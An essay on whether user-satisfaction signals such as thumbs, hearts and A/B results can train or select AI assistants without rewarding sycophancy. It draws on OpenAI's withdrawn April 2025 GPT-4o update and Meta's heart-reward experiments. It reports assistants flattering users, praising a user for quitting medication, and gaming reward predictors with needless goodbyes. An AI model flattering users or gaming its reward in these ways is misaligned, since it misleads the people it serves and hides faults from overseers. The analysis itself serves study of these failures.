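# User satisfaction feedback and sycophancy in AI assistants: can the two be separated?

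## What is measured, what is trained, and what separating them would mean

In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or doubt. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, describes it as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would do them good. The behaviour drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew the update within days.

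Companies that run AI assistants judge them partly by whether users approve of the answers, and some also train on that approval. But users sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. The open question is whether a company can measure user satisfaction and use the results without rewarding sycophancy.

### Sycophancy and ordinary agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that confirms it. Let c stand for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y* for the truth. The agreement is sycophantic when y = c but y* ≠ c. If the user had written 6, the same confirmation would count as genuine agreement, because y = c = y*. The two replies might be worded identically, so nobody could tell which was sycophantic without working out the subtraction.

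*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false belief that the user's message conveys, either outright or through the framing of a question. It excludes errors of competence, such as a model getting 18 − 12 wrong for everyone.

Personal questions are harder because there is no y* to look up. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) mentions a model that is given one side of a relationship and agrees that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user. The partner may in fact be manipulative, but the model is too confident, since it has only one person's account and no way of getting the other's. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition for such cases that does not require a factual error. Affirmation is sycophantic only if it comes at the expense of independent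 judgement or of a correction that was due. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement do not qualify by themselves.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term inappropriate agreement for much the same thing: endorsing a claim, or failing to challenge it, when it warrants correction. The paper first classifies the user's claim, using seven labels that range from valid through contested to unverifiable, and then looks at how the model responded. A user who says a partner's remark hurt is reporting a feeling that nobody else can check, and a model can fairly acknowledge it. If the user goes on to diagnose the partner, the model has reason to doubt the diagnosis. The scheme also covers the opposite mistake of strongly challenging a valid claim. Disagreeing with a user who is right, or withholding support from them, is over-correction.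 Any test of a remedy for sycophancy has to count over-correction, because otherwise a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, covers both kinds of case. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks that the factual content of an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question. For matters of judgement, such as a critique of the user's own work, it asks for constructive feedback and a reasoned view. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the Spec clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

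*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers define sycophancy differently but share a worry that training puts the user's approval ahead of accuracy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing split between substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts towards the user's, and social sycophancy, where the model may praise or validate the user without changing its judgement. Researchers broadly agree that substantive sycophancy is bad, but whether social sycophancy is bad depends on the context. Two studies that both report a rate of sycophancy may therefore be measuring different things.

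### The signals a company collects

User feedback comes from the people who use a deployed assistant. Its most familiar form is the pair of thumbs buttons under a response. According to Anthropic, pressing one on Claude's website also shares the conversation with the company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta develops the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists several other signals: a "love" emoji, a written comment, and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of the response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, adds the tone of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the next day. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this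 as a sign that the product is useful.

A company uses these signals to compute satisfaction metrics, such as the share of responses that get a thumbs-up. To compare two versions of a model, it runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns each user one version and looks at how the two groups' behavior differs.

Preference data records which of two or more responses a person preferred, usually after seeing them side by side. That person is sometimes a user in the middle of a conversation, but often a paid annotator who works from guidelines and reads someone else's conversation. A user who asks about a quarrel with a partner or a plan to quit a job has a stake in being right that the annotator lacks.

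All of these signals need interpreting. In explaining why they tried each one, Nie and colleagues treat a thumbs-up as a sign that a response was helpful or accurate. It often is, but a user who has just been told that their partner is to blame may press the same button out of relief, and may come back the next day for similar answers.

### From feedback to reward

A user gives a thumbs-up to one response they have already read. Training requires scores for thousands of responses at a time that no user has seen, so the company builds a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict the score a response would get.

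With side-by-side choices, the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, with r for the reward,

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that a person will choose either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. If people choose the answer that agrees with them 60 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, the fitted model will score that answer about 0.4 points higher. Thumbs or emoji reactions provide no pair to compare, so the reward model is instead a classifier trained on responses marked 1 if they received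 the reaction and 0 if they didn't. It predicts the probability that a new response will receive that reaction.

Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is any score that the model is trained to raise. OpenAI uses a weighted combination of several, which measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

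Left alone, the loop would chase the score without limit, so developers usually add a term that holds the model near its starting point. Shapira and colleagues write the standard objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π is the model in training, π_base is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π's responses have drifted from those of π_base. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high-scoring responses over what the starting model would have said. The model changes little when β is small, but as β grows, the reward shapes its responses more, including any extra score the reward model gives for agreeing with the user.

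Feedback can also affect training indirectly. In rejection sampling, which Nie and colleagues use, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the next version of the assistant learns to imitate the highest-scoring one.

### The central argument

The case that satisfaction and sycophancy go together is short.

1. Users approve of some answers because the answers are good, and of others because the answers agree with them.
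2. A satisfaction metric adds up approvals and holds no record of the reason for each.
3. A model can therefore reach a higher score by answering better or by agreeing more, and a procedure that favours high scores favours both.
4. So whatever raises the metric tends to raise agreement too, including agreement with users who are wrong.

Step 2 is close to true by construction, at least for a bare thumbs-up. Step 1 is an empirical claim, and the question is how often it holds, for which users and on which topics. Step 4 needs the word "tends" because approval may rise while sycophancy falls, for example if a company fixes a fault in its model's arithmetic. The conclusion holds only if the agreeing responses that a model might plausibly give to a mistaken user earn more approval, on the whole, than the correcting ones. They may not, because someone who wants working code quickly finds out if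 the assistant was wrong to call it bug-free.

The argument is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the law as M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. The discrepancy does harm only when it varies between responses, because a constant one wouldn't change which response scores highest. The harm is greater if the discrepancy's extremes reach further than the goal's. In the paper's strong form of the law, which arises when the discrepancy has a thick enough tail, a higher M goes with a *lower* G among the top scores. Flattery is a plausible source of such a tail, because praise has no obvious upper limit, whereas correctness does.

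This formula does not show that the same agreement belongs to G when the user is right and to ξ when the user is wrong. Subtracting all agreement therefore would not fix the metric, and user feedback cannot distinguish the two cases because it does not record whether the user was right.

### Three ways to separate them

The simplest proposal is to monitor thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but never train the model on them. Staff would investigate sudden changes in the ratings. This keeps the most useful part of the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI. But training would lose information about what real users want, which annotators working from guidelines may not supply.

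A company can keep training on user approval and offset the pull toward sycophancy by adding another term to the reward, such as a separate score for honesty. That score might come from an AI judge, a language model that scores responses against written criteria. The crudest version is an agreement penalty, an amount λ (lambda) subtracted from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false claim. The penalty has to be large enough: if the sycophantic answer leads by 0.4 points, as in the example above, a penalty of 0.3 leaves it ahead, but a penalty of 0.5 puts the correction ahead. It also has to be applied accurately, because mistakenly penalizing agreement with true claims teaches the model to argue with users who are right.

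A company can also change the data that trains the reward model, by dropping or reweighting records, writing new ones, or asking different people. If the data contained plenty of cases in which the user was wrong and the preferred response said so, the reward model would be less likely to reward agreement for its own sake. Nie and colleagues already do something similar for style by filtering out pairs of responses that differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that the preference model does not learn to rely on those features. A program can count emoji, but filtering for sycophancy requires somebody to decide whether the user was right.

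Offsetting, like the previous remedy, depends on a judgement of the user's claim that comes from outside user feedback, and neither remedy can be better than that judgement. Monitoring seems to avoid this problem only until the company has to choose what to release.

### Choosing a release is also optimisation

Suppose a company has four candidate versions of its assistant and has trained none of them on user feedback. It runs an A/B test and releases the one with the most thumbs-up. The invented numbers below split each version's approval rate into a part that came from good answers and a part that came from agreeing with users who were wrong.

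| Version | From good answers | From sycophancy | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4% | 54% |
| B | 52% | 3% | 55% |
| C | 49% | 8% | 57% |
| D | 51% | 5% | 56% |

The company sees only the last column and picks C, which has the worst answers and the most sycophancy. The candidates differ more in how much they agree with users than in how good their answers are, so agreement determines which one the company picks.

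Shapira and colleagues describe the same operation on a smaller scale, where a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. N plays the role of β, so more candidates mean more optimisation pressure. Companies apply this kind of selection to whole models. Nie and colleagues say that engagement can't be optimised directly, because it is a statistic of user behaviour and provides no gradient for training. They instead describe increasing it over successive versions, using reward models to suggest the direction and a week-long A/B test for every model update. Han and colleagues use a single predictor of users' heart reactions both as a reward signal and as a gate for releases, though they want other checks alongside it, including factuality and safety. When OpenAI explained why it had launched the update it later withdrew, it cited positive signals from users who had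 tried it.

Selection is still a weaker force than training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that the two differ in kind. If a developer draws models at random and keeps the first that passes a test, the chance that it has the property the developer wanted equals the share of passing models that have it. The procedure doesn't teach any model to beat the test. That seems right, and selection is also smaller in scale, since a choice among eight candidates carries at most three bits of information, while a training run has thousands of update steps.

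Using user ratings only to choose between models, rather than to train them, gives limited protection against sycophancy. The choice doesn't create new ways of pleasing people, but it does pass on whatever link between approval and agreement the candidates already have, and the effect can build up if the next generation starts from the chosen model. A company that keeps thumbs-up ratings out of the reward but releases whichever model gets the most of them is still using the metric for more than monitoring. To use it only for monitoring, the company would have to treat a change in the ratings as a reason to read the conversations, and base the release decision on what it found there.

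## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the new version, but the company released it because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later investigated the episode for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

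### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and gave few details about it.

Users started complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Another told it that he was going to stop taking his medication, and the reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Neither reply states a checkable falsehood, so a test of factual accuracy could have missed both. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative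 emotions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour wasn't good enough. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, published the old and new wording, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The change replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

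The old prompt briefly looked like the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on the Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. But Willison reports that OpenAI later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers said that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap. According to The Decoder (2025), Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and an instruction can't simply switch it off.

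On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

### How the training had changed

For an update like this one, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines them into a single model, and then evaluates that model for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

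The change that drew the most attention added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes, taken together, had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and that this had probably amplified the shift. The weakening did not require such a bias in the thumbs data, because adding any signal to a weighted combination reduces the share of the older ones.

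OpenAI did not say what the primary signal consisted of or how it restrained sycophancy. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, so the company had no direct way to notice that the restraint had weakened.

Memory is a less certain cause, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that such features are very hard to test. A tester who opens a new conversation has no history with the model, so the company would have to invent users with a range of histories, and it could never cover them all.

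Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, guesses that OpenAI built a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". "Always" is too strong, because the result also depends on each reward's weight. But a model could plausibly raise its predicted rating more easily by changing its tone than by getting more answers right.

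OpenAI's explanation is credible, but little published evidence supports it. The company wrote it within a week of the rollback and hedged it with "may", "believe" and "likely". It published neither the weights of the reward signals nor any ablations, which are repeat training runs with one component left out. An ablation without the thumbs signal would show whether the model became sycophantic anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more firmly that teams at OpenAI examined the components of the update and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. They don't describe the tests behind this finding, and their claim is narrower than OpenAI's, which blamed several changes acting together. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

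It isn't clear how new the signal was. In the April post, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one of the usual ways it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, but in the May post it called the thumbs-based reward "additional". Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the data this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. Both posts could be accurate if OpenAI had earlier used thumbs data less directly, for instance to choose training examples, but it hasn't said so.

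More information about the update may become public. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### How the update passed review

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. One version, which became known inside the company as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

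By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected because they were used to judging a system by whether it impressed people as research.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language.

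The two accounts differ on how explicitly staff identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if staff were already using the word, OpenAI had a more specific warning than a sense that something was off.

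OpenAI's other checks gave it no reason to stop the release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, which is a different problem from a model flattering ordinary users. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some experts told the reporters they were astounded that OpenAI did not have one.

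OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because some testers disliked it. It launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the automated tests and A/B results ahead of the vibe checks. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that a company like OpenAI looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and says that researchers are trained to trust a measurement over a gut feeling.

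User approval had therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward signal in training and then as the deciding evidence when OpenAI chose to release it. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which were partly the same kind of data as the new reward. If the reward had taught the model to win approval by agreeing, the model could be expected to win approval in the test too. OpenAI set aside the judgement of its expert testers, the one group whose assessment did not depend on whether users were pleased.

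OpenAI has not published the size of HH's lead, or said whether the rival candidates had also trained on thumbs data. If they all had, the A/B test could only compare models with the same fault. If only some had, HH may have done better in the test because of the same data that made it sycophantic.

An A/B test averages over everyone who takes part, while a public backlash comes from the people who mind most, so users in the trial could like a model that other users went on to ridicule. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Social media may also have contributed to the backlash, since someone whom ChatGPT calls a genius might believe it until other people post screenshots of the same compliment.

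OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The explanation fits the thumbs signal, which records a reaction to a single response, better than it fits the A/B test, where HH also did better on daily return, a longer-term measure. The test gave no sign that users were tiring of the flattery, though a trial that ran for months might have.

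### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback returned users to a late-March version that OpenAI called GG. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) had described that update as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with clearer writing and fewer emojis. Many users described it differently. On 22 April, two days before the HH rollout began, Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* that the March update had already made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Altman seems to have agreed, writing during the backlash that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which included GG, had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (VentureBeat, 2025).

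According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI still went back to GG because it had gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. OpenAI could not keep those gains and remove GG's manner just by choosing an older release. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that anything had improved.

GPT-4o was sycophantic even before the update. VentureBeat reported in another article that researchers tested several companies' models on requests for personal advice and found sycophancy in all of them, including a version of GPT-4o from late 2024.

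If the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in the April update, it cannot have caused the sycophancy of the version that the update replaced or of the model from late 2024. At most, it explains why the April update was worse than the version before it, and the update's other changes may also have contributed to that difference. If OpenAI had already been using the ratings less directly, they might have contributed to sycophancy in the earlier versions too. In either case, withdrawing the April update did not eliminate sycophancy, so there must have been other sources. Annotators' comparisons of responses are an obvious candidate, because they were used to train reward models long before April 2025.

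According to The Decoder, Parakhin said that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to flatter people, using human feedback, because users are extremely sensitive to frank assessments of their personality. That would explain sycophancy before the April update, but Parakhin was not describing the April training run. Lambert disputes that the flattery was intentional. The people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies told him that they were not thinking about user retention at all, and he attributes the episode to an error in training and evaluation. Both explanations could be partly right, since choosing releases by user approval can favour flattery without anyone intending it.

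GG's behavior mattered more in practice than HH's, because HH was in general use for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some people throughout the spring and summer of 2025. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and at least some of the conversations began before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives were already getting puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

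### What OpenAI promised to change

In the May post OpenAI set out a number of changes to how it reviews and releases models. It said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good
- add evaluations for sycophancy to the release process, and better tests of whether a model follows the Model Spec
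- give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase and comment on it before launch
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

In its April post, OpenAI had also said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and would let users choose among several default personalities. It reasoned that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

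The first item on the list matters most, since it would have allowed the testers' doubts to stop HH. But OpenAI didn't say how strong such doubts must be, so a future team could still decide that they were too vague to outweigh a good A/B result. The promise about announcements is easier to check. OpenAI's release notes for 28 May 2026 cover an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that mainly made its replies easier to read and better paced, the kind of change the company had once released with little comment.

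OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward or to stop choosing releases by user approval. In August 2025 it said that it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how, and that it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. Even so, by October it had an internal target for daily users.

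### Whether to train on thumbs data at all

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the May post but thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that a reward signal should never come from users. He wrote that a model that learns to cheat on a maths test gives answers that are technically correct but don't hold up, whereas a model rewarded for users' reactions will try to manipulate the users. Shear's comparison understates how much harm a bad answer can do, but he has a point, because manipulation is harder to detect. Someone else can check a wrong proof, whereas a user who has fallen for flattery will report being satisfied.

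OpenAI, by contrast, called the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal "often useful" and treated the problem as a poor balance among rewards. Lambert largely agrees, but he criticizes OpenAI for training directly on user data "without sufficient controls in place" and for making its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests. On this view, a company can keep using the signal with the right weight.

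That weight is hard to find. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and its other figures all improved as the model got worse. Those figures could not have shown whether it was better to halve or double the weight of the thumbs signal. Careful weighting therefore needs a separate measure of sycophancy. Even with one, Lowe's caution would still apply to any other bad behavior that thumbs data rewards and that nobody has yet written a test for.

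A company could also train only on thumbs-down ratings. Lambert finds it obvious that people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. Using only thumbs-down ratings would remove the direct reward for flattery, but some of the problem would remain because people also get frustrated when an assistant correctly tells them they are wrong.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, suggested a different cause in a remark that Lambert quotes. He said that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, and that researchers had paid too little attention to who does the judging. By that reasoning, thumbs ratings, which always come from the person who wrote the prompt, are riskier than annotators' choices, although annotators may also prefer an answer that agrees with the user.

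## Training on users' reactions: Meta's experiment and a simulation

OpenAI has never published a comparison between its April 2025 model and one trained without the thumbs reward. Meta has published a similar comparison for its assistant, Meta AI. Han and colleagues trained three models whose training differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions, then tested all three on real users.

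### Predicting hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to put a heart on it, and they do so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han and colleagues describe the heart as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with retention. They counted a new user as retained if the user was still active between 8 and 14 days after their first active day, and they adjusted for how many prompts and images each user requested on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day ratio of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down.

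These figures compare users, though, not models. Someone who likes the assistant on the first day will probably give more hearts and also come back, whichever version they are talking to. So the regression doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users.

To build the reward model, Han and colleagues gathered a million responses, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and marked whether the user had given a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they oversampled responses that had received one until these made up a tenth of the data. They then trained a fairly small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a response had received a heart. Given one response that had and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time.

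Users tended to give hearts in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing, often to end a conversation warmly. They also gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers. The researchers concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style. The model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom gave refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to address that problem.

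Han and colleagues suggest scale as one way to improve the reward model, and a larger one might evaluate facts more accurately. But it would still be trained to predict hearts. Users may well give a heart to a wrong answer they believe, so even a perfect predictor would sometimes score a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer.

### What happened as the weight rose

All three models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In each, the helpfulness reward, based on annotators' choices, had a weight of 0.7, and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline model, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each model learned from the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt, with the usual penalty for drift. Meta then A/B tested the models with at least a million prompts each.

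| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Heart reactions in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts are large only in relative terms. A rise of 28 per cent takes the rate from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The moderate model's gain is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may have sent dozens. The aggressive model's gain is much more certain.

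Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at about 4 per cent for the moderate model and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the average gap held for a typical prompt, the formula given earlier implies that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive model's about 56 per cent of the time, and to the moderate model's about 52 per cent. The average loss is modest, though it could be much larger on some kinds of question. The researchers had found that hearts and helpfulness generally go together. They attribute the loss to a limit on how much optimisation training can do, so that optimisation used to raise hearts can't also be used to improve helpfulness.

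The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The models also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the aggressive model used the word about four times as often as the baseline did. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive model said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

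The study did not measure sycophancy. Han and colleagues report no tests of the three models' factual accuracy or of how they respond when the user is wrong. Some of the changes could accompany more validation, especially in relationship support, where a follow-up question is the obvious way to find out what the partner might say. But a cheerful model can still correct people, and the published results don't show whether these models did.

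An ordinary sycophancy test on all three models would have taken little effort and could have shown whether they agree with mistaken users more as the weight increases.

Meta used each reward to score responses to a separate set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not apply to the responses scored for hearts. An honesty reward added in the same way to offset sycophancy would have to work indirectly, with the model carrying over what it had learned on other prompts. Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward hearts only when the same response also scores well for helpfulness. That might stop the needless goodbyes, but it would stop flattery only if the helpfulness score did not reward flattery too.

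### A good predictor and a bad target

Before training on heart reactions, Han and colleagues checked whether their reward model could predict them. The reward model scored responses to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chat model, none trained directly on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions in Meta's earlier A/B tests of those versions. The researchers therefore consider the score a useful check before a release, but warn that using it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

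The correlation of 0.95 is high, but it shows only that the reward model predicts hearts. The ten versions differed for many reasons, and a version that gave better answers may well have earned more hearts because of them. Once training rewards the reward model's score, the model being trained can also raise that score by saying goodbye, which is easier than giving better answers.

The forecast remained fairly good even then. Compared with the baseline, the predicted score rose by about 18 per cent for the moderate model and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent. The predictions were too high, but they ranked the three models correctly. Users do put hearts on goodbyes, but the connection between a heart and a good conversation had weakened. A company that checked only whether its predictor still worked would have found nothing wrong.

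It is also unclear whether the extra hearts benefited Meta. The researchers chose hearts because they are linked to retention, but they report no retention figures for the A/B test and acknowledge that longer-term engagement is a separate matter. A model that hurries people out of conversations could plausibly receive more hearts even as people visit less often.

Nie and colleagues, who develop Meta's chat characters, had a different problem when a reward model failed to predict users' reactions. They use reward models to compare each new version's responses with those of the version before. A reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version's responses higher 70.7 per cent of the time, when the figure for successful versions had usually been between 50 and 65 per cent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time.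 In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a figure above 65 per cent as a warning that training has gone too far. This limit restrains the effect of any bias in the reward, including a bias towards agreement, but does not remove the bias.

The same team also decided that predictions of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. In a small study, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation had agreed well with the main preference model across several versions. But Nie and colleagues found a number of ways in which training could exploit the predictors:

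- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reward the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups come mostly at the end of a conversation, where people exchange pleasantries such as "have a good night".
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the response.
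- The predictors give too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues say that the pleasantries reproduce the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because wishing someone good night doesn't endorse a false belief. But the example does show how a reward can come to favor a habit because of when people happen to press the button.

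Meta's team kept the thumbs-up and continuation predictors as extra scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling. This is a gentler use, but users' approval still affects what the next model learns. The team's main checks on its models cover emoji, preachiness, false refusals and positive sentiment, among other things, but not whether the models agree with users who are wrong. Over 15 versions, preachy responses fell from about 25 per cent to under 18, and responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45 per cent to 60. Both changes may be improvements in a chat character, but they could also hide a growing reluctance to correct users.

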